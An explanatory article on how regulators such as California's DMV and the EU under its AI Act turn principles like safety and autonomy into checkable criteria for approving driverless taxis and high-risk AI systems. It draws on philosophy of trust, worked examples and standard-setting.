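# Trust in autonomous systems: how regulators turn ethical principles into technical criteria for relying on AI

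## What it means for a regulator to trust an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example, but the term also covers some medical software, some weapons and the newer AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for a user. Before such a system is used in public, a regulator often has to decide whether it may operate and on what terms. The laws behind these decisions set broad aims such as safety, fairness and human control, but an approval requires a property that an inspector can check and a value that counts as a pass. Much of the difficulty in regulating autonomous systems lies in turning those aims into criteria this specific.

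In 2026, California had to decide whether Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, could carry paying passengers in San Diego with nobody at the wheel. Two state agencies had to agree. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It grants a permit once it has the required information and is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and on 21 November 2025 it extended Waymo's permit to new parts of the state. The California Public Utilities Commission then considers passenger safety. Its staff approved the service on 14 August 2026. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they read Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company describes its own procedures for protecting riders, asked for more information about children riding alone and about large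 disruptions, and found the plan complete.

San Diego's transit authority had protested, fearing that stalled cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say and expected harm to the taxi trade. Commission staff ruled all of this out of scope, saying that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that the other issues belonged in a separate rulemaking. But the DMV had approved the new areas some weeks before the power cut, so it could not have taken the event into account, and Commission staff considered disruptions only by reviewing the procedures Waymo described to them. The first public rides began on 1 September, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026).

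### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

These officials let other people rely on the cars, which is different from trusting the cars. Relying on a system means acting on the expectation that it will perform, and bearing the harm if it does not. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing in front of a driverless taxi relies on its brakes.

Trust involves an attitude towards someone. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defined it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", where ill will includes indifference as well as malice. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them. People can also keep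 relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, shoppers with nowhere else to go still buy from the local shop, counting on the owner's wish to protect his profits.

Baier also held that one person trusts another with some particular thing and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, so she has acted in an untrustworthy way even if she meant well.

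A third notion, trustworthiness, covers the properties of a system, and of the people who answer for it, that justify relying on the system. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, argue that trustworthiness belongs to the system, while trust is something users grant or withhold, sometimes wrongly. They reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI and found that many use the two words interchangeably. In 108 of the papers, trust came up alongside transparency and explainability, often on the assumption that explanations build trust, but the evidence for that was mixed. The distinction matters to a regulator because a reassuring screen in the back seat may raise passengers' trust without improving the brakes.

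Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, express the same gap in terms of probability. They define trust as a person's estimate, at a given time, of the probability that a system will later behave as that person prefers. That probability is the system's trustworthiness. Because people eventually either accept a system or do not, Zhu, Xu and colleagues add a threshold. If the estimate is above it, the person accepts the system and the harm that follows if it fails.

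### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would say that what Zhu and colleagues call trust is only reliance. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that if A trusts B to do something, A has confidence in B, believes B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. An AI system can meet these three conditions. But A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A expects B to act out of either good will towards A or a commitment to what B owes A. Current AI lacks the feelings needed for good will and cannot bear the responsibility needed for commitment, so people can only predict its behaviour from its past performance. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct, but they would be unwise to call that trust.

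Ryan criticized the European Commission's expert group, whose 2019 ethics guidelines included the technology itself among the things that should earn trust. The concern is partly practical, because treating a car as the trustworthy party also makes it the party responsible for failures, so its makers can avoid blame.

One objection is that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one, and a theory on which they are all mistaken has to explain the mistake, as *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, points out. This objection is fairly weak, because such talk can be explained as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use the tool, as *Ethics of AI in Medicine* does. Simion and Kelp offer a stronger alternative, which *Beyond the algorithm* summarises. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which does not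 require good will. A machine's obligations come from the function its designers intended and the function it has acquired through a history of successful performance. A taxi strongly disposed to fulfil both functions would count as maximally trustworthy, even if it had no inner life.

The most common reply is to accept the point about machines and look for trust elsewhere. Ryan accepts that people can trust the developers and organisations behind an AI system. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality" in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. They add that people can trust a procedure. Someone might ride in a taxi made by a company she dislikes because she has confidence in the rules the company must follow, in which case she is partly trusting the regulator.

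Whether the word "trust" fits a car matters little to a regulator, because even on Ryan's view an inspector would want to examine Simion and Kelp's two functions, doing what the designers intended and having a record of doing it. But the distinction between the machine and its maker matters a good deal, as the end of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, shows. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that on 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began. Better software might have fixed the car, but if Cruise did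 hide what the car had done, officials had reason to doubt everything else the company had told them.

### How a regulator's decision differs from a rider's

A rider who dislikes the idea of a driverless taxi can take the bus, but a cyclist in the next lane or a firefighter whose engine is stuck behind a stalled car has no such choice. Ryan notes that people who never hand a task to an AI system are still exposed to it. Baier later made a related point about her own definition in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), where she said that accepting vulnerability need not begin with a voluntary act. People can find themselves trusting without having decided to, but that does not mean they have consented to the risk. Officials who approve a system accept a risk for others and mostly do not bear it themselves, so they owe reasons that a stranger could examine, not just a hunch that would be good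 enough for a rider.

Those reasons rest largely on evidence from the manufacturer, which writes the application, runs the tests and holds the recordings. California's newer rules call for more of this evidence. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The regulator still depends on the manufacturer for this material, though outside reports can reduce that dependence. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew about stranded driverless cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report each stranded car, including whether it stopped on rail tracks, which is close to what worried San Diego's transit authority.

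A regulator also has more options than a rider. It can prohibit a system, approve it, allow it with conditions, or suspend an existing approval.

New York City is the clearest current case of keeping driverless taxis out. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions, at a time when Waymo was running in ten other US cities. So a prohibition need not rest on a finding about safety. By contrast, the Commission came close to outright approval in August 2023, when it let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In a request published by its transport agency, SFMTA, the city asked for a rehearing, objecting that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and required no data about blocked streets.

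A regulator can also let a system operate under conditions. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, according to the Assembly's paper, Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections, but the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet. Under the new rules, the DMV can order such a cut. It can also restrict places, road types, hours, speeds and weather, or require a person in the car.

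In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem. Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* reported that rides on city streets continued. Within a week of the ban, The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that the company had expanded its service area in San Diego, where it had offered no freeway rides, by 80%.

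### The two errors

Whatever a regulator decides, it decides without knowing for certain how safe the system is. It can therefore go wrong in two ways.

| | The system is safe enough for the task | The system is not safe enough for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator approves** | The public gets the benefit, such as fewer crashes or rides for people who cannot drive | Error: reliance on an unsafe system. Riders and bystanders suffer harm that a refusal would have prevented |
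| **The regulator refuses** | Error: refusal of a beneficial system. Crashes that it would have prevented still happen | The refusal prevents harm |

Duenser and Douglas describe the same two errors in individual users, who misuse a technology when they trust it too much and leave it unused when they trust it too little. For a regulator, a wrongful approval is easier to see than a wrongful refusal, because its victims can be identified and there is often video. A wrongful refusal also has victims, but nobody can say which of next year's crashes a driverless taxi would have avoided. Some of the 29 letters supporting Waymo's application came from groups concerned about wrongful refusal, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California.

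A little arithmetic shows how the errors bear on the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe enough, *B* the benefit the public loses if the regulator refuses a safe system, and *H* the net harm if it approves an unsafe one. Approval has the better expected result when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the regulator should approve once the system is more likely than not to be safe. If wrongful approval is nine times worse, the regulator needs to be more than 90% confident that the system is safe. This is one way to set the threshold that Zhu and colleagues leave open. Starting with a small fleet shrinks *H* and *B* together, so the required confidence stays roughly the same. But a small fleet produces evidence about *p* while mistakes do less harm, which is the reason to start with one.

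The formula doesn't account for who benefits and who is harmed. A blind passenger may get the benefit while a road worker is injured, and adding the two together doesn't show whether that is fair. The table also treats "safe enough" as a single fact about a system, although safety can depend on where the system operates. In November 2026 the DMV judged the same company's cars a hazard on freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

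### From a principle to a number

One of California's new rules shows how a regulator turns an ethical principle, a general statement of what matters, into something it can check. The principle here is public safety, which means that driverless cars should not endanger people during an emergency. In January 2023, San Francisco officials complained that stalled driverless cars had obstructed traffic for minutes to hours. A fire crew blocked by one needs to reach someone who can deal with it.

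That need suggests a technical criterion, meaning a property that someone can measure or inspect, together with a method for checking it. Here the property is how long a company takes to answer a call from first responders. An inspector could check it by placing test calls or reviewing call records. The DMV set the threshold, the value the measurement must meet, at 30 seconds.

The principle of public safety doesn't determine whether the time limit for answering a call should be 30 seconds, 20 or 60. A company could also meet the 30-second limit by answering every call in ten seconds, but then take half an hour to move the car. The DMV's other rules partly cover that gap by requiring companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message and to report how long each stranded car stood still. A single principle usually needs several criteria, and even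 together they may not capture all of it.

Choosing criteria is one step in a longer decision. In practice the steps overlap, but each depends on those before it, and for a driverless taxi they run roughly as follows:

1. Define the task and the operating limits, which are the places, conditions and uses that the approval will cover.
2. Turn the principles in the law into requirements that a company can meet and an inspector can check.
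3. Choose what to measure, and the value that counts as a pass.
4. Decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether to compare the car with an average human driver or a better one.
5. Test whether the car meets the threshold.
6. Judge the safety case, including how far to believe the company that wrote it.
7. Decide what a human must still do, for instance from a remote support centre.
8. Approve in stages, watch what happens on the road, and withdraw the approval if necessary. With the freeway ban the DMV withdrew part of one, and so redrew the operating limits from the first step.

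## Defining the task and the operating limits

A regulator can only approve a driverless car for particular conditions, because the car's safety varies with them. Consider a hypothetical car that causes one injury per million miles in ordinary weather and 20 per million in heavy rain. With the same software, it would cause about 1.4 injuries per million miles in a city where 2% of its miles are driven in heavy rain, and 4.8 in a city where 20% are.

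An approval covers a task, a setting, a user and a set of exclusions. If a hospital tests an X-ray model on adults, with radiologists reading the output, the results provide little evidence of how well it would work on children, or in a clinic where a nurse reads the output. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in 2026, defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Under that definition, performance can be measured only against a stated purpose.

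### Operating limits for a vehicle

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that require automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). This standard applies only within the car's operating limits, called its "operational design domain", so a maker that sets narrower limits has less to prove. The maker must describe the geographic area, the type and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and light, and the other traffic, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft.

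For an imaginary taxi service, the limits might read like this:

- **Roads:** mapped city streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, and no freeways.
- **Conditions:** day or night, but no snow, ice, or fog that cuts visibility below 150 metres.
- **Traffic:** pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary cars, but no streets where police are directing traffic by hand.
- **Fallback:** if any of these conditions stops holding, the car pulls over at the nearest safe place and calls remote support.

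A limit is only useful if the car can detect it or the operator can enforce it. The edge of a map is easy to detect, but fog is harder because the car has to measure visibility and may already be in the fog by the time it has done so. The limits should therefore include a fallback, which aims to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a brief from the JRC, the EU's research centre, said that the field still needed new ways of reaching that condition and of testing those methods.

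Stopping, the obvious fallback, can replace one danger with another if the car stops on a trolley track. A whole fleet can also go outside some limits at once. If the cars are limited to roads with working traffic lights, a power cut puts every car in the area outside that limit within seconds, and a fallback that is harmless for one car may block a district when 200 cars perform it together.

The UN rules still lack a common vocabulary for describing operating limits. The working group behind the rules listed it as later work, according to *ADS IWG*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Until that vocabulary exists, two makers can mean different things by "light rain". The driving task also excludes the choice of destination and route, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Because the route determines whether a car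 ever meets a freeway, a regulator also needs to know what keeps the route planner inside the operating limits.

### Intended purpose

For most other products, the "intended purpose" serves the same function as a car's operating limits. The AI Act defines it as the use that the maker intends, including the specific context and conditions. The maker states this purpose in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation, and must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds suited to the purpose. Any other use is misuse, which the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable" if it may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

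An intended purpose is usually harder to enforce than a vehicle's operating limits. An operator can program a car to stay off freeways, but an image model cannot detect whether a radiologist will look at its output, so the limit holds only if the hospital keeps to it.

### How the AI Act sorts uses

The Act bases duties on how a technique is used, so a single technique can fall into several classes. For example, an employer may not use software to infer employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings the same software is legal but high-risk, and whoever uses it has to tell the people it analyses.

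The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibitions, including bans on social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The newest, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

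High-risk uses are legal, but the maker must meet requirements on risk management, data and documentation, among other things. These requirements will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on how the use qualifies as high-risk.

One route to high-risk classification is through product safety law. The AI system must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require an outside body to assess it. A component can qualify because it is meant to prevent harm, like a camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks in, or because its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would count software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide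 or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules the heating would not count, since a fault would lead to a cold house or a higher bill. The 2026 amendment wrote this distinction into the Act.

AI in cars and aircraft can count as high-risk this way, but the Act leaves the requirements to vehicle and aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the amendment moved machinery into the same group.

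The other route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Sorting job applications is on it, and so is credit scoring. A maker can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk, if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
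- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly.
- It prepares the ground for someone else's assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Makers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe a tool that ranks job applicants as merely "preparatory". The draft guidelines partly prevent this. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class either, because, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines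 High-Risk AI Systems* points out, human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, describes separate transparency duties for chatbots, which people might mistake for a person, and for synthetic audio, images, video and text, which must be marked as synthetic. A high-risk system can also have these duties. Most other uses, such as music recommendation, face no specific requirements under the Act.

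### Why classify by use

The main argument for classifying AI systems by use is that harm depends on use. A rule for "neural networks" would put the same burden on a heating schedule as on a surgical robot, and would need rewriting whenever engineers changed their methods. Classifying by use also lets regulators consider factors unrelated to the technology. Before the Commission adds a use to the list, it must consider, among other things, whether a person can override the system, whether the outcome can be reversed, and whether the people affected can opt out.

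The approach has two weaknesses. The list covers only the uses its drafters thought of, and the Commission can add new ones only within the eight existing areas. Regulating a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation, unless product law or a prohibition already covered it. The larger weakness is that a system is classified by the purpose its maker states, even though the harm depends on how people use it. People seldom use a lift or a gas boiler in ways far from its stated purpose, but they can do so with a general-purpose model. The EU did not rely on use alone for these models. The Act regulates them according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

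A regulator deciding whether people can rely on an AI system is still better off starting with how it is used, because its capabilities alone do not show who would be hurt or how often.

### One model, two uses

Consider a model that gives each chest X-ray a score for how likely it is to show something urgent. A hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 500 show an urgent problem, and the model wrongly gives 20 of those a low score. (These figures are invented too.)

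At first the hospital uses the score only to order the radiologist's queue. The 20 patients go to the back, and the radiologist finds their problems late. Then the hospital starts discharging low-scoring patients without a radiologist looking at their images. The model makes the same 20 mistakes, but the hospital now sends those patients home without finding their problems.

| | Ordering the queue | Discharging without a radiologist |
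|---|---|---|
| **Harm from a missed problem** | Treatment starts hours late, which can be fatal for a collapsed lung but matters little for a slow-growing tumour | The disease goes untreated until symptoms bring the patient back |
| **Harm from a false alarm** | A healthy patient jumps the queue and others wait longer | A radiologist reads an image unnecessarily |
| **Who can catch a miss** | The radiologist, who reads every image | Nobody, unless the hospital rereads a sample |
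| **Evidence needed** | Waiting times for urgent cases with and without the model, and whether radiologists read low-scoring images less carefully | The rate of missed disease among discharged patients, for each patient group and type of scanner, with follow-up over months |
| **Exclusions needed** | Images that the model cannot score, which go to the radiologist in the usual order | Also children, poor-quality images and any disease the model cannot detect, if the tests did not cover them |

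Evidence for using the model to order the queue is not enough to justify using it to discharge patients. A study of waiting times may show that urgent patients are seen sooner on average, even if the model puts a few of them last. Evidence for discharge must show how often the model misjudges urgent patients, because those patients could be sent home.

The legal class may not change. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which probably covers sorting the image queue in an emergency department, even though a radiologist later reads every image. Elsewhere, the class depends on whether medical-device law requires an outside assessment, as it does for most software that informs a diagnosis. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets the Commission limit the Act's duties where such product laws already cover them.

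The Act treats a change to a high-risk system as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it alters the purpose assessed. Using the score to discharge patients instead of ordering the queue is such a change, so the system needs a new assessment. If the hospital makes the change, it takes on the maker's legal duties for that system, including the documentation and the assessment. Connecting the score to its discharge software clearly counts as a modification. Merely telling doctors to send low-scoring patients home is less clearly one, because the software stays the same, but it still breaches the hospital's duty to follow the instructions for use.

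### Who sets each limit

Legislatures decide which uses are illegal and which areas count as high-risk. Regulators can narrow what remains, as California's DMV did when it took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways, and the Commission can add or remove uses on the Act's high-risk list. Within those bounds, the maker writes the purpose or the operating limits. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, can narrow them further, such as by using an X-ray model only on adults. If it widens them, it may take on the maker's duties.

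Regulators check a system's task and operating limits at different stages in different sectors. California's DMV considers a driverless car's operating area before the service starts. Under the AI Act, the maker decides whether its system has a high-risk purpose and national authorities supervise that decision, so a mistake may be discovered only after people have begun to rely on the system.

### How limits fail

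Operating limits can be so narrow that a system exceeds them in ordinary use. Makers have a reason to set narrow limits, because they need not test the conditions they exclude. A freeway permit that excluded construction zones would be close to useless, because a car on a freeway will sooner or later meet one, as three Waymo cars did in November 2026. Regulators can check for this problem by asking how often normal use would take the system outside its limits. If this would happen weekly, the limit shows where evidence is missing but does little to protect anyone.

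Marketing can also undo a stated limit on use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a product would still be classed as high-risk if its terms of service excluded recruitment but the company's website showed it ranking job applicants. The same would apply to a product marketed as suitable for almost any purpose if its maker did not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

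People may misuse a system without being encouraged to. The JRC brief warns that people outside a driverless car, who have never read its instructions, may exploit the fact that it will always stop. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but it is less clear about what they must do next. One clause ties protective measures to the risks of intended use, while a later one calls for reducing all the risks the maker has evaluated. The new ban on intimate images is stricter. It applies even to images the maker never intended, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

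Deployers can also change a system's purpose without noticing. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* imagines that Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with Copilot, its general assistant, and that someone at one customer does it anyway. The customer might then become the legal provider of a high-risk system, which one lawyer calls a "massive time bomb". The original maker normally has to give a new provider its technical documentation and tell it about known failures, but not if it clearly said that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Microsoft therefore might not have to help, and the customer could have to prove that Copilot is fit to judge job applicants without seeing how Microsoft tested it.

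## Turning ethical principles into requirements and standards

California's rule that calls from first responders must be answered within 30 seconds was easy to derive from the principle of public safety, because a blocked fire crew clearly needs someone to pick up the phone. A principle like "respect for human autonomy" has no such obvious measure. Before an inspector can check compliance, people have to agree on what the principle means and what it requires in the case at hand, and they can disagree about either.

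The steps go from value to norm, requirement, criterion and then test. A value is something that matters, such as autonomy. A norm is a rule for what people should do about that value in a particular setting. A requirement is something the system must do or have, and the criterion and test are used to check whether the system meets it.

### From a value to a test

In *Design for values* (2024), the philosopher of technology van de Poel arranges the first three links in a "values hierarchy", with values at the top and design requirements at the bottom. A lower item specifies a higher one by spelling out what it means in the given context, and designers adopt the lower item for the sake of the higher one.

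*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), from the Delft Design for Values Institute, reports a lecture example about designing a henhouse. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements for that norm include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. A builder can work from those figures, but animal welfare does not determine them, and 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farm-technology project IoF2020, points out that people translate values into norms and norms into requirements rather than deducing them. Someone can therefore accept the value and reject the number without contradicting herself.

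She can still ask whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether it is sufficient. In van de Poel's example, a norm about living space is clearly appropriate but not sufficient, since a hen also needs somewhere to lay, so the example includes a second norm about nests.

Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered but said that his method did not cover it. Likewise, no chain of requirements for AI covers whether a system should be built in the first place. The EU, for example, prohibits most uses of software that infers employees' emotions at work, however well its technical criteria are written.

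Getting from a value to a norm also requires deciding what the value means, a step that is easy to miss. The Delft institute's post argues that the hierarchy needs a fourth level for this. Van de Poel calls the step conceptualisation and illustrates it with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app can collect more, but users must be able to decide who sees what and to change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, the designers must build in rules that let a doctor but not an employer see a diagnosis.

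Autonomy, too, can be interpreted in different ways. IoF2020 treats it as a matter of informed choice, so its norms include not manipulating users, and its requirements include always showing the available options with their pros and cons. Autonomy can also mean that people keep control over what machines do. For a tool that ranks job applicants, informed choice means that an applicant should know a program is ranking her and perhaps be able to ask for a person instead. Human control means that the recruiter should be able to overrule the ranking, but this does little for applicants outside the top ten if the recruiter never looks at them.

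The control reading, carried all the way down, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Level | For a tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| **Value** | Respect for human autonomy |
| **What it means here** | People keep control over decisions that a machine helps to make |
| **Norm** | The recruiter decides whom to reject, and does not leave it to the ranking |
| **Requirement** | The recruiter can see why the tool ranked someone low, and can overrule it |
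| **Criterion and threshold** | Of the good applicants whom the tool wrongly ranks low, recruiters move at least 80% back up |
| **Test** | 40 recruiters each handle 50 applications, in which the testers have deliberately ranked five good applicants too low |

The test contains 200 planted mistakes, so the recruiters have to catch 160. A criterion that only required the screen to have an override button would be much easier to check. An inspector could do it in a minute, but the tool would pass even if the recruiters caught only 20 mistakes. The designers added the button to give recruiters control over the decision, and it doesn't do that if nobody presses it, so checking that the button exists is not enough.

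Going up also helps locate a disagreement. Two people arguing about the 80% may agree on everything above it, or one of them may think the second row leaves out the applicant. People can also agree on a requirement while holding different values. A recruiter who wants her professional judgement respected and a union worried about discrimination might both want the override. Van de Poel calls this an "overlapping consensus", a term he borrows from John Rawls.

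Letting a recruiter override a hiring tool can bring autonomy into conflict with fairness, because a recruiter who can correct the tool's mistakes can also bring back her own prejudices. Van de Poel describes four ways of handling conflicts between values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis, or they can set a minimum for each. They can also specify one of the values differently, for instance by letting the recruiter overrule the tool only with a written reason, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. Regulators mostly use minimums, which are easy to enforce. But someone must still choose each minimum, and a stricter one for autonomy may make the one for fairness harder to meet.

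### The European principles

The European Union has tried to build such a chain for AI in general, starting with the Commission's expert group, which Ryan criticised for treating the technology itself as something to trust. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists their four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it made a decision.

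The group derived seven requirements from them:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

These are called requirements, but most are closer to van de Poel's norms. The one on agency and oversight, in SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), says that AI systems should support human agency and should not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy", which is not specific enough for an engineer to build to. The guidelines also predicted that the principles would conflict and recommended accountable deliberation when they did, as LexBlog notes, but this leaves the outcome open.

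In 2020 the group published a self-assessment list (ALTAI) that turns the seven requirements into questions for developers. It asks, for example, whether they have a procedure to keep users from relying too heavily on the system, and whether someone can safely abort an operation. These questions are much closer to checkable criteria than the requirements are, but the list has no pass mark, and developers judge their own answers. The list comes with a glossary, but *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) found it still too loose to settle what the terms mean.

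The AI Act made part of this binding. Its article on human oversight requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Among other things, they must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. For the applicant-ranking tool, this extends the chain to the fourth row of the table. The Act does not specify what share of the tool's mistakes a recruiter should be able to catch. Its article on accuracy likewise requires an "appropriate" level, and several choices about what "accuracy" means must be made before anyone can measure it.

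Research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, found that developers struggled partly because they could not relate legal norms to technical work. Di Scala and colleagues, who cite this research, expect the AI Act to cause similar problems. They propose a shared vocabulary that links what each component does to the principles it helps or harms. A recommender, for instance, may support robustness by giving consistent results but increase bias by favouring items that are already popular. The vocabulary would help developers see which principles are at stake in a design choice, but not decide how much bias is too much. Di Scala and colleagues also warn against using it as a stamp of approval.

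### What a harmonised standard does

The EU planned to fill this gap with harmonised standards, European technical standards that support a particular law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how they are made. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that cover most products, a request naming the legal provisions that need support. A joint technical committee then drafts the text through national delegations, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex maps each clause to the part of the law it supports, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The national standards bodies then comment and vote.

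The standard takes legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that then follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppose a standard for hiring tools included the test with planted mistakes. A maker whose tool passed could point to the result, and an authority that still thought recruiters had too little control would have to show why. Another maker could use its own method but would have to defend it in detail.

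Whether a manufacturer follows standards can also affect who assesses its product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards. Under the EU's amending regulation, a manufacturer whose product counts as high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications exist, an outside body must assess the product, even if the product law alone would not require it.

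### The missing standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had come out, covering quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to organise its work. The others were still in development.

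Part of the difficulty in writing these standards is technical. Standards normally describe methods that independent laboratories can repeat with the same result, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same AI model can give different outputs for the same input. Drafters therefore have to decide how much variation is acceptable before they can define a test. Evaluation methods for AI are also immature. Makers often update a model after it has been assessed, so drafters must specify which changes require a new assessment.

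The EU gave the late standards as one reason for amending the law in 2026, along with the slow appointment of national authorities and the late arrival of other guidance. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date both legislative bodies adopted the amendment, but the text in the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

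| | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed high-risk uses**, such as ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

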